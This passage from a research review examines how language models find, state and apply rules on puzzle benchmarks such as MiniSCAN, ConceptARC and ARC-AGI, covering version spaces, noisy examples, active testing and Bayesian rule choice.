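In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers, then named words from it and asked for a running total of their numbers. The prompt contained all the knowledge and instructions the models needed. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later.

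Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did much better and did not show this effect. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 passed 2,100. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. Their result makes it more likely that GPT-4's trouble with MiniSCAN was also a failure of execution, though it counts somewhat against this that GPT-4 did not improve when it thought step by step.

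A model can fail to carry out a rule on long inputs even when the prompt explains how. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B, a model without built-in reasoning, whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Some prompts also told the model to scan from left to right and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. These instructions helped on short and moderate-length sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences got longer.

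*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) proposes a deeper cause, that models learn to recite procedures and to carry them out along separate pathways. Its evidence is that instructions and worked calculations form separate clusters in a model's internal representations. This is suggestive at best, because such different kinds of text might well form separate clusters even without separate pathways.

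### Newer models and their own rules

In those tests of long procedures, the researchers supplied the rule. O'Brien and colleagues studied rules that models wrote themselves. They used arithmetic puzzles with altered meanings. In one type, every number reads backwards, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223. The model saw worked examples, explained its reasoning and answered a new question. When the answer was wrong, O'Brien's team checked whether the model had applied its own explanation correctly.

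GPT-5 had followed its stated rule in 98% to 99% of its wrong answers, and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, in 75% to 92%. GPT-5's mistakes therefore came almost entirely from finding the wrong rule. GPT-4 had the opposite problem on MiniSCAN, where it found good rules but could not apply them.

There are three reasons for caution about these percentages. GPT-5 wrote the explanation and the answer in the same response, so it could have fitted one to the other. The paper also describes its measure inconsistently, once as whether the model applied its own rule and once as whether the rule reproduces the examples. Finally, most of these rules take only a step or two, so the results may not hold for longer ones. Converting answers to another number base takes more steps, and Qwen2.5-72B got only 43.6% of those questions right even when the prompt stated the base, compared with 85.3% when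 the prompt gave the rule for reversing digits.

Mittal asked four models when they would refuse requests in each of 45 categories of harm, then sent them requests in fresh conversations, where the rules they had stated were no longer in their context. The reasoning model o4-mini behaved as its rules predicted 80% of the time on average. The other three, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, scored between 25% and 55%. But o4-mini gave no testable rule for 13 of the 45 categories, and Mittal left those out of its score. Also, every type of rule in the study predicts a refusal for the clearly harmful requests, so a model that refuses more often scores higher whatever rule it stated, and o4-mini refused the most.

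### Acting on a rule in a game

Outside a test, a model may have to act on a rule over several moves. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a set of text games by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), the player must defeat a guardian that only one kind of weapon can beat. Records of earlier games show which weapon worked on which guardian, but not the underlying rule, which depends on the guardian's class (such as ranger) and role (such as berserker). The player goes to the armoury, buys a weapon, travels to the guardian and attacks, and has to make another trip if the weapon is wrong.

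The rule determines the weapon in four of the eight tasks. In the other four, it determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual or drinking a potion.

| Form of rule | Weapon tasks | Extra-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Class and role each add to the weapon's size | Class and role each add to the number of rituals |
| Compositional | Class sets the size, role sets the colour | Class sets the action, role sets whether it comes before or after buying the weapon |
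| Conditional | Class decides whether role sets the size or the colour | Class decides whether role sets the action or its timing |
| Override | Class sets the size, but one role always needs the same weapon | Class sets the step, but one role always needs the same step |

The first measure rewards efficient success, since a player with no idea of the rule can still win by trying everything. If there are *n* options to try and the player wins on attempt *t*, then

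*efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)*.

With five weapon sizes, a win on the first attempt scores 1, a win on the third scores 0.17, and a win on the fifth scores 0. (The 0.17 follows the paper's formula, but its worked example gives 0.42.) The final score is the efficiency of the wins multiplied by the share of games won.

For the second measure, the researchers ask the player, separately from the game, to state the rule. A language model compares the statement with the true rule and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points, which the researchers rescale to a 0-to-1 range. The model's scores agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters' scores agreed with each other.

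People averaged 0.64 on efficient success and 0.71 on stating the rule. The strongest of six models, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.51 and 0.41, so people led by 13 and 30 percentage points. Only seven people took part, each playing one version of each task, so these gaps are rough estimates. At least one model beat the human average for efficient success on three of the four weapon tasks, but people were ahead on all four extra-step tasks. On the compositional extra-step task, the best model scored 0.12 and people scored 0.57.

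The two measures rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across the 48 combinations of model and task, where 1 would mean that the combinations rank in the same order on both measures. For people, the correlation is 0.85. We would expect this if players who find the rule use it, but easier tasks could raise both scores without players using the rules they state. For models on the extra-step tasks, the correlation is only 0.36 and could be due to chance. Some models also played fairly well while stating the wrong rule.

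Zheng and colleagues tested the link more directly by varying how much the records revealed. On four tasks, efficient success rose until the records were just sufficient to determine the rule, then levelled off, even when the researchers doubled the number of records. This suggests that the two models they tested were using the rule. On the conditional weapon task, success instead followed the odds of winning by copying a weapon from the records.

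Models often scored lower when they had to act out an answer than when they could state it. On the extra-step tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 27 points higher when it only had to name the step than when it had to play the game. Qwen3.5-27B instead scored 11 points higher on those tasks when it played the game, perhaps because the game allows another try after a mistake.

The researchers also had models write several candidate rules before playing, check them against the records and follow the best one. This is close to Qiu and colleagues' loop, except that the model does the checking itself. The method raised Qwen3.5-27B's efficient success from 0.42 to 0.87 on the compositional weapon task and from 0.33 to 0.65 on the override one. GPT-5.4-mini, which was already at 0.93 and 0.83, changed little. Neither model gained reliably on the extra-step tasks. The researchers capped most models' responses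 at 512 tokens (a few hundred words), which leaves little room for the long written reasoning that helped in Sinha and colleagues' test. Reasoning models may therefore be able to do more with a rule of their own than these games show.

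## Choosing among rules that fit the same examples

A rule can get every seen example right and still be the wrong rule. Qiu and colleagues printed GPT-4's rule for the list puzzle, "remove the last occurrence of each number", beside rules that two people wrote for the same examples. One person's rule amounts to "keep each number that has already appeared". In Python, the two rules differ only in which part of the list they search:

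```
def remove_last(numbers):
    return [n for i, n in enumerate(numbers)
            if n in numbers[i+1:]]   # does n appear again later?

def keep_repeats(numbers):
    return [n for i, n in enumerate(numbers)
            if n in numbers[:i]]     # has n appeared already?
```

Both functions give the correct output for all four printed examples. For [76, 42, 17, 76, 17], both return [76, 17], but `remove_last` keeps the first 76 and the first 17, while `keep_repeats` keeps the second of each.

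`remove_last` and `keep_repeats` give different outputs for [1, 2, 2, 1]. `remove_last` deletes the second 2 and the final 1, which leaves [1, 2]. `keep_repeats` skips the first 1 and the first 2, because neither number has appeared before, and keeps the rest, which gives [2, 1].

Both functions drop one copy of every number, so their outputs can differ only in order, and only if at least two different numbers repeat. The first three printed examples therefore could not have distinguished them. The second person's rule, to output a number *n* − 1 times if it appears *n* times, doesn't specify the order, so it is compatible with both functions. The four printed examples do not determine which function is correct, though the puzzle's other seen examples may.

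### Version space and identifiability

The version space is the set of all rules, within some class *H*, that are consistent with the seen examples *S*:

*V(S) = {h ∈ H : I(h)(x) = y for every (x, y) in S}*.

Each new example either removes rules from this set or leaves it unchanged. The examples identify a rule when all the remaining rules give the same output on every possible input. By this definition, the front-to-back and back-to-front programs for removing last occurrences are the same rule, while `remove_last` and `keep_repeats` are different rules.

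Identifiability depends on the choice of *H*. If *H* contains every Python function, no finite set of examples can identify one of them, because adding a clause about a list outside the examples produces a different function that still fits. Researchers have to restrict *H* before they can claim identifiability.

If the class is small enough, a computer can check every rule in it. *Beyond Prediction* did this for 48 yes-or-no rules about items with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A typical rule requires the first attribute to be at least medium and the fifth to be at most medium. For rules that join three conditions with "and", the median number of other rules that fit the same examples was 1,013 after five examples, 24 after twelve and zero after thirty. For rules that require at least three of four conditions, the medians were 41,537, 660 and 4. After 100 examples,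 47 of the 48 rules were the only ones in their class that still fit, and after 200 all 48 were.

The same paper gives a bound for cases where nobody can check every rule. Suppose there are *R* rivals, and each disagrees with the true rule on at least a share *δ* of inputs (averaged over those where the right answer is yes and those where it is no). If half the examples come from each kind of input, the chance that any rival survives *n* random examples is at most *R*(1 − *δ*)*ⁿ*. To keep this chance below *η*, it is enough to have

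*n ≥ (ln R + ln(1/η)) / −ln(1 − δ)*.

With 1,000 rivals that each disagree with the true rule on at least 10% of inputs, 94 examples bring the chance that any rival fits them all below 5%. If some disagree on only 1%, the formula gives 986 examples. This bound is cautious, and fewer examples were usually enough in the enumeration, but it shows why near-copies of the true rule are hard to exclude. A list puzzle should need fewer examples than a yes-or-no rule, because a list of numbers can rule out many more rivals than a single "yes" can.

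Zheng and colleagues chose the examples in their game so that players could identify the rule. Suppose the records show that a large red weapon beat a ranger who was a prophet, and a short purple one beat a captain who was a chirurgeon. From these records alone, being a ranger might determine the size, the colour or neither. If a third record shows that a ranger who was a chirurgeon needed a large purple weapon, then changing only the role changed only the colour, and changing only the class, from ranger to captain, changed only the size. Zheng and colleagues included comparisons like these and showed every class and role at least once. The records still do not show what a captain who is a prophet needs. A player can work that out only by assuming a rule in which class and role act separately.

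Qiu and colleagues used a weaker check. They looked through the list puzzles by hand and judged that eight examples were generally enough to describe the pattern. Zheng and colleagues criticise the earlier work because several rules may still have fitted the evidence.

When the examples don't identify a single rule, a model's failure to recover the intended one is weak evidence about the model. If the puzzle's author had `remove_last` in mind and a model that saw only the four printed lists answered `keep_repeats`, a grader would mark it wrong even though its rule fits the lists. Success is also harder to interpret, because the model may just prefer the same kinds of rules as the author. Unintended rules that fit the examples do occur in practice, for instance on the ConceptARC grids.

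Rules that fit the same examples but differ on other inputs are also common in programming. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's model o3-mini ten input-output examples of each hidden Python function. The model's first program passed all ten examples on 67.6% of problems. A testing tool then searched for inputs on which the program and the hidden function differed. Only 38.9% of problems had a first program that passed this test too, so more than four in ten of the programs that fitted all the examples were wrong. Some of the differences may matter to few users. In one case, a program that checked a list for duplicates failed because the hidden function raised an error on unusual inputs and the program did not.

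### How the search shapes the surviving rule

A reader normally sees only the rule that the search kept. Because the search keeps rules that score well, that rule reflects the selection process as well as the model. Suppose only 5% of the rules a model writes fit all the examples. If it writes 64 independent rules, as many as GPT-4 proposed per puzzle in Hypothesis Search, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. The reader would then see a fitting rule on nearly every puzzle, and could easily mistake a rule the model rarely writes for its usual interpretation.

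The filter also discards information about how often the model proposed each rule. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) studied text-editing tasks for which a model had written both right and wrong programs that fitted the one given example. A program drawn at random from those that fitted was right on all the test inputs 66.6% of the time. When the researchers first merged programs that produced the same outputs, then drew at random from the distinct behaviours, the figure fell to 37.6%. The model had evidently written programs with the right behaviour more often than programs with a typical wrong one.

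Choosing from more candidates can make the result worse. On MiniSCAN, Qiu and colleagues got 95% task accuracy when GPT-4 wrote one rule in each of three rounds, and 85% when it wrote five per round. They suggest that picking the highest-scoring rule may have favoured rules that fit the seen commands but generalised less well.

Refinement adds a bias of its own, because GPT-4 tended to patch its first rule with exceptions. In one list puzzle it began with "remove the value 2", and its next version was to remove 6 if it is present and otherwise remove 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the examples were these:

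```
[2, 5, 7]  ->  [5, 7]
[6, 2, 9]  ->  [2, 9]
```

The first version fails on the second list, but the patched version and the simpler rule "remove the first number" each get both lists right. The two rules differ on [8, 3, 4], which the patched rule leaves unchanged and the simpler rule turns into [3, 4]. The loop's score does not penalise exceptions, so a rule with one exception per example could reach a perfect score without capturing any pattern. An "if" clause about one specific number may therefore reflect which example the previous version failed on more than it reflects the task.

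### When some examples are wrong

If a seen example contains an error, the true rule is not in the version space. Qiu and colleagues tested this on the list puzzles by replacing one or two numbers in the outputs of one, two or four of the eight seen examples (12.5%, 25% or 50%). The table gives task accuracy in percent.

| Model and method | No errors | 1 of 8 wrong | 2 of 8 wrong | 4 of 8 wrong |
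|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one rule, no refinement | 42.4 | 38.8 | 23.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5, full loop | 35.6 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude 2, full loop | 36.0 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

A single wrong example cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 by more than half. GPT-4's accuracy also fell substantially when it used the full loop, but it fell only 3.6 points when GPT-4 wrote a single rule and stopped.

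The loop probably makes the problem worse. With one corrupted example, the true rule scores 7/8, so the loop sends it back to GPT-4 for revision. If GPT-4 then adds an exception for the corrupted example, the new rule scores 8/8 and replaces the true one. Telling GPT-4 that some examples might be wrong helped, but accuracy remained well below its level on clean examples.

People struggle with errors too, and a puzzle with a wrong example may not have a clear answer. Qiu and colleagues therefore had people write rules for puzzles with one wrong example, and asked other people to compare these rules with GPT-4's. They measured how often the judges rated a rule at least as good as the other at matching the examples. Without a warning about errors, this rate was 58% lower than on clean puzzles for GPT-4's rules and 39% lower for human rules. With a warning, the drops were 31% and 34%, so GPT-4's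 rate no longer fell more than the human rate.

### Held-out examples and better questions

Held-out examples show that the patched rule above is wrong if any of the lists contains neither 2 nor 6. But they distinguish two rules only if the rules give different outputs for at least one example. If no held-out list has two numbers that repeat in different orders, `remove_last` and `keep_repeats` will both score 100%. Once someone uses the held-out examples to choose between rules, those examples are no longer held out, so the final check needs new ones.

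Wei and colleagues argue that, for this reason, fixed tests can miss subtle differences, so their testing tool searches for inputs on which the particular program being tested differs from the hidden function. The tool needs access to that function, which a benchmark's designers have but a scientist studying an unknown process does not. Even with access, no tool can determine for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output, so a pass means only that the search found no difference.

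A researcher who doesn't have the hidden function's code can still ask for its output on a well-chosen input. Besides the two list rules, a third rule also fits the four printed examples: keep one fewer copy of each number and put the largest first. The table shows what a researcher would learn from each of three possible questions.

| Next input | `remove_last` | `keep_repeats` | Largest first | Rules eliminated at worst |
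|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 5, 8] | [5] | [5] | [5] | 0 |
| [1, 2, 2, 1] | [1, 2] | [2, 1] | [2, 1] | 1 |
| [1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 3] | [1, 3, 2] | [2, 1, 3] | [3, 2, 1] | 2 |

The last question is the best, because any of the three answers leaves only one rule. Lee and colleagues choose inputs in this way. For each input *x*, they find the answer *y* that would eliminate the fewest rules, then pick the input for which this worst case is best:

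*x\* = argmaxₓ minᵧ |{h ∈ V : h(x) ≠ y}|*.

If each question eliminates at least a fixed share of the remaining rules, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

In their system, another language model answers each question by choosing among the outputs that the rival programs produce. On the text-editing tasks, asking these questions raised accuracy to 93.3%, from 66.6% for a randomly chosen program that fit the examples. On one-row grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 24.0% to 71.8%. Asking about randomly chosen inputs gave the same accuracy but took more questions (144 instead of 131 on the text-editing tasks).

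These were only the tasks whose candidates included both right and wrong programs. On the full sets, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 82.5% for text and from 16.7% to 49.4% for grids. These gains were limited because questioning cannot recover a program that the model never proposed. A wrong answer from the second model can also eliminate the right program.

### Models that choose their own tests

A model that proposes a rule can also choose what to test next, and it may choose badly. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in people in 1960. He told them that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them propose other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers rising by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The hidden rule was any increasing sequence, so every triple that matched their guess also fitted the hidden rule and could not prove the guess wrong.

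Joshua Klayman and Young-Whee Ha later worked out when such tests are useful. If a guess is narrower than the true rule, only a case outside the guess can refute it, and if the guess is broader, only a case inside it can. If the guess and the true rule partly overlap, either kind of case may refute the guess.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a word game and tests 12 models on 100 games each. A model sees three items, such as three vertebrates, and has up to 20 turns to find the hidden category, such as "animal". On each turn it can state its current guess and propose three more items, and a second copy of the model tells it whether they fit. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without built-in reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%.

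Models that mostly tested items matching their own guess did worse. Such items made up between 66% and 82% of tests by the models without built-in reasoning, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of these tests and success was −0.78. The games were built so that first guesses would usually be too narrow. This favours testing items outside the guess, so the result does not show that doing so is always better. The failed games also contained more guesses that only partly overlapped with the true category. In some, the model focused on spelling, guessing for example that all the items began with the same letter.

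A correlation across models does not show whether changing the tests would change the results. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Failing to Falsify*, using number triples and prompting models to consider opposites or to track a rule and its complement together. The average success rate among six reasoning models rose from 42% to 56%. But turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models raised their success rate even though their tests became more confirming, so better testing cannot be the only difference between strong and weak models.

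### Short rules and probable rules

When no further examples are available, choosing among rules that fit the same examples requires another criterion. One option is to prefer the shortest rule, which disfavors rules with many exceptions. Length barely separates the two list rules, though. "Remove the last occurrence of each number" and "Keep each number that has already appeared" are both seven words long, and the second is only two characters shorter in Python. Length also depends on the language, since a rule that needs a page of Python may be a single command in a language designed for grids.

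Bayes' rule offers a more general approach. If *p(h)* is the probability of a rule before any examples (its prior), and *p(S | h)* is the probability of the examples if that rule is true, then

*p(h | S) = p(S | h) p(h) / Σ p(S | h′) p(h′)*,

where the sum runs over all the rules under consideration. For a list puzzle without errors, *p(S | h)* is 1 for every rule in the version space and 0 for the rest. The choice among rules that fit therefore depends entirely on the prior.

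Bayes' rule can also tolerate errors in the examples. Suppose each example has a 10% chance of having a random output, drawn from 100 equally likely ones. The true rule gives a corrupted example a probability of 0.1/100, or 0.001, while a rule with an exception for it gives about 0.9, so the exception makes the rule fit about 900 times better. But if the prior halves for every extra bit (binary digit) needed to write the rule down, a rule whose exception takes more than ten bits still loses. Ten bits is barely more than one typed character, so a clause about one particular list would be rejected, unlike in Qiu and colleagues' loop. If the exception is real, a few more examples of it will outweigh the penalty for its length.

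*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) applies this to rules in English. In one task, people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, and judge which other numbers belong. A language model proposes up to 100 concepts, such as "powers of two", and a second step translates each into Python. The method then weights each concept by its prior probability and by how well it explains the numbers, and uses a weighted vote to predict whether another number belongs.

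Here the examples can favour one fitting rule over another because the method assumes that they are random members of the concept. If a concept has |*C*| members, each example has a probability of 1/|*C*|, apart from a small allowance for errors. After seeing 16, "even numbers" (50 members) is about eight times less likely than "powers of two" (six members, from 2 to 64), before counting the prior. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, it is (50/6)⁴, or nearly 5,000, times less likely. This argument doesn't apply to the list puzzles, where someone else chose the inputs and a rule only has to predict the outputs.

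On a harder set of 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, the method accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers, much more than GPT-4 alone. This depended on fitting the prior to human judgements. A prior taken directly from a pretrained language model was highly sensitive to syntax because it measures how likely a sentence is, so two wordings of the same rule can get very different scores. The fitted prior favours rules that people tend to guess, so it predicts people's answers well but may not find the true rule. The method can weigh only concepts that the language model proposes, and Ellis is unsure whether it would scale to complex systems of rules.

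Keeping several weighted rules shows the reader the remaining uncertainty more accurately than presenting only one. If `remove_last` and `keep_repeats` had equal priors and no other rule fit the examples, the prediction for [1, 2, 2, 1] would be split evenly between [1, 2] and [2, 1].

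## What a reader learns from the rule

After a search selects a rule, a person can follow the rule's steps, predict its output for a new input, and find the step that causes a mistake. They can then change that step and run the rule again.

Bongard problems, a set of picture puzzles from 1970, make a good example. Each puzzle has six drawings that fit a concept and six that don't, and the solver has to find the concept. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, had models that can process images write programs for these puzzles. One puzzle separates compact shapes from elongated ones. A simple program for it could measure how round a shape is and compare the result with a threshold:

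```
def is_compact(shape, threshold=0.6):
    roundness = 4 * pi * shape.area / shape.perimeter**2
    return roundness > threshold
```

A circle has a roundness of 1. A bar made of five squares in a row has an area of 5 and a perimeter of 12, so its roundness is 0.44 and the program correctly labels it elongated. But the program gives the same label to a plus sign made of five squares, which has the same area and perimeter. No threshold can separate the two shapes, so the reader knows the measure is at fault. One possible replacement divides the longer side of the box around the shape by the shorter side, which gives 5 for the bar and 1 for the plus sign. The reader can also predict, without running anything, that the new version will fail on a thin diagonal bar, because the box around it is square.

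Using readable steps need not reduce accuracy much. When Langenfeld and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the right concept in words, it labelled held-out drawings with 82.1% accuracy through programs and 83.5% by judging them directly. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 86.5%. But the combined system judged drawings directly whenever no program labelled at least 90% of the example drawings correctly, so in those cases a reader has no steps to follow.

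### Right answers with unintended rules

Reading a rule can also reveal that a correct answer rests on the wrong idea. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases on ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles designed to be easy for people. Its 480 puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task.

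They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, the models saw each grid as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. They had to return a rule in words along with the output grid. The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and the answers covered all three:

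| Source | Rule, shortened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

A correct-unintended rule fits all the seen examples but misses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

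Gemini's rule depends on the colour numbers, which are arbitrary. Suppose three shapes of equal size are, from top to bottom, blue (1), yellow (4) and red (2). Gemini's rule removes blue and red because they have the two lowest numbers, and these happen to be the top and bottom shapes. If yellow and red swap places, the rule still removes blue and red, but red is now in the middle. On the real test grid, Gemini's output was wrong.

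Sorting rules into these classes takes judgement. To see how much, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of them on average, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if the annotators had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. The average kappa was 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of about 49%. The labels are fairly reliable, but a difference of a few points between two models could come from the labelling.

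The next table gives the results for text input, with medium reasoning and access to Python. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns divide the correct grids into categories.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
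| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

o3 was about as accurate as people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people.

Based on the study's percentages, o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fit the examples. Someone who reads the rule can therefore judge much better whether to trust the grid.

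Some shortcuts would pass every test. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the bottom shape in a stack as the colour that fills the smallest share of the box around it. This works for the seen examples and all the test grids, presumably because the other shapes hide part of the bottom one. It could fail if a hollow shape were on top of the stack. A reader can work this out from the rule, but would have no reason to suspect it from marking the grids alone.

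More test grids would catch some of these rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each, partly because the originals have been public since 2023 and recent models may have seen them in training. The most accurate open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Because they scored only the grids, they cannot tell whether a model that got seven out of ten had an unintended rule or made mistakes in applying the intended one. Having the model state its rule would help to distinguish these cases.

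### How fair is the comparison with people?

People saw the ConceptARC puzzles as coloured pictures, so they could not have sorted shapes by colour number. Nobody has tested whether people would use such shortcuts if they saw digits. When o3 received images instead of text, 30% of its correct grids still came with unintended or incorrect rules, but a model that misreads a picture can end up with a rule that only looks like a shortcut.

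The human data are also incomplete, because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If we leave those out, people's share of unintended and incorrect rules rises from 7% to 9%. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, which is very unlikely, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

The bigger gap is that the data contain no rules from people who got the grid wrong, and shortcuts are especially likely in wrong answers. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers that people gave on ARC-AGI-1. A language model tried to reproduce each wrong grid by editing a few lines of a correct program, and succeeded in 49.1% of 7,402 attempts.

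One of these puzzles requires colouring the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that picks the rightmost shape, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, 20.9% matched programs that fit some but not all of the seen examples. Another 1.7% matched programs that fit all of them, like the unintended rules on ConceptARC. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.5-27B, on a smaller set of puzzles, were 40.0% and 6.7%.

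People did not state these rules themselves, and half of the reproduced errors fit two or more programs, so the programs show only what people might have been doing. Still, people seem to take shortcuts too, and the 7% figure covers only correct answers.

Beger and colleagues also tested whether the digits affect how newer models perform. They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 with each digit replaced by an arbitrary symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They suggest that the model has overfitted to the digits and may be using numerical shortcuts. But unfamiliar symbols might lower accuracy for other reasons. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on MiniSCAN when the outputs were invented words instead of colour names, and neither version had numbers to exploit.

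### Right rules with wrong answers

When the models received the grids as images, the pattern reversed. Accuracy dropped sharply, but all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

| Image input | Intended rule (% of puzzles) | Correct grid (% of puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |

When o3 stated the intended rule, it still produced a wrong grid about half the time. Many of the mistakes seem to come from misreading the picture. Beger and colleagues found wrong grid sizes, slightly misplaced objects or confused colours in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Access to Python, which lets a model run image-processing code, raised o3's accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%.

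When a model produces a wrong grid, it may have missed the concept or misread the picture, and the rule it states helps to tell which. If the rule is right, improving the model's vision is the more promising repair. Accuracy therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts when the input was text and underestimated it when the input was images.

### What a match between rule and grid shows

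Beger and colleagues treat the rules as reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning because they judged that rules and grids nearly always agree. With text input, they found that the rule accurately described the grid in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. With images, all three were above 93%, but the grading must have been lenient. On about a fifth of the image puzzles, o3 stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, so the graders must have accepted many of these pairs as matches because the model had misread the picture.

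Even a strict match would not show that the rule caused the grid. As with GPT-5's explanations of arithmetic puzzles, the model wrote both in a single response and could have fitted one to the other. In a puzzle where the answer is the middle colour in the input, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule: take the least frequent colours, sort them by number and return the second-lowest. Claude's answer was correct, but both this rule and the intended one give that colour, so the answer doesn't show which rule Claude used, if it used either.

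The rules also vary from run to run. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, as text and without Python. The share of rules in each class hardly changed between runs, but a model's three rules for the same puzzle all fell into the same class only 54% to 56% of the time. Some of this variation may come from the labelling, since two annotators sometimes disagree about the same rule, but much of it must be real. One rule is therefore evidence about one response, and a reader who wants to know how a model usually handles a puzzle needs rules from several runs.

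### How people and models word their rules

Qiu and colleagues compared GPT-4's rules with rules that people wrote for 50 list puzzles and 50 MiniARC grids. GPT-4's rules were often as good as people's or better on the lists, but were often long and hard to interpret on the grids.

One grid puzzle works like the video game Tetris, in which a falling shape completes a row and the row disappears. One person's rule began "Drop the object", and went on to delete any full row and drop whatever was left. GPT-4's rule goes through the grid cell by cell, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 4 for yellow:

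- A 4 becomes 0.
- A 1 stays 1 if the cells to its left and right are both 0.
- A 1 in the last row stays 1.
- Every other cell becomes 0.

With some effort, a reader can see what is wrong with GPT-4's rule without running it. No clause puts a 1 in a cell that did not already contain one, so nothing can fall. In another person's rule, the yellow blocks slide down and the remaining blocks turn blue. If that rule is correct, GPT-4's cannot be.

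People could write short rules because they relied on what readers already knew about things like staircases, mirrors, and lifting or filling. Anyone who has seen an object fall knows that it stops when it lands on something, but a programmer has to specify that, along with what counts as an object. The "Drop the object" rule also leaves out the change of colour. It's easier to read than GPT-4's rule, but anyone who wanted to run it would have to add the missing details.

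Beger and colleagues found a similar difference in vocabulary on ConceptARC. People's rules more often contained words such as "object", "shape" or "line", and models' rules more often contained words such as "cell", "row" or "value". They chose the word lists after reading the rules, so they treat this as a preliminary result. The format may explain part of the difference, because people saw shapes and the models saw rows of digits.

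### Do written explanations help people?

A rule can look clear without helping anyone do the task. In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed that a learning system should teach people what it has learned well enough to improve their performance. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested model-written explanations against this standard in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*.

The rules came from a system that learns logic programs from examples without a language model. To find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit, it learned to pick the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. Language models then turned the programs into plain English, other language models scored the results, and the researchers chose the final texts from the top-scoring quarter.

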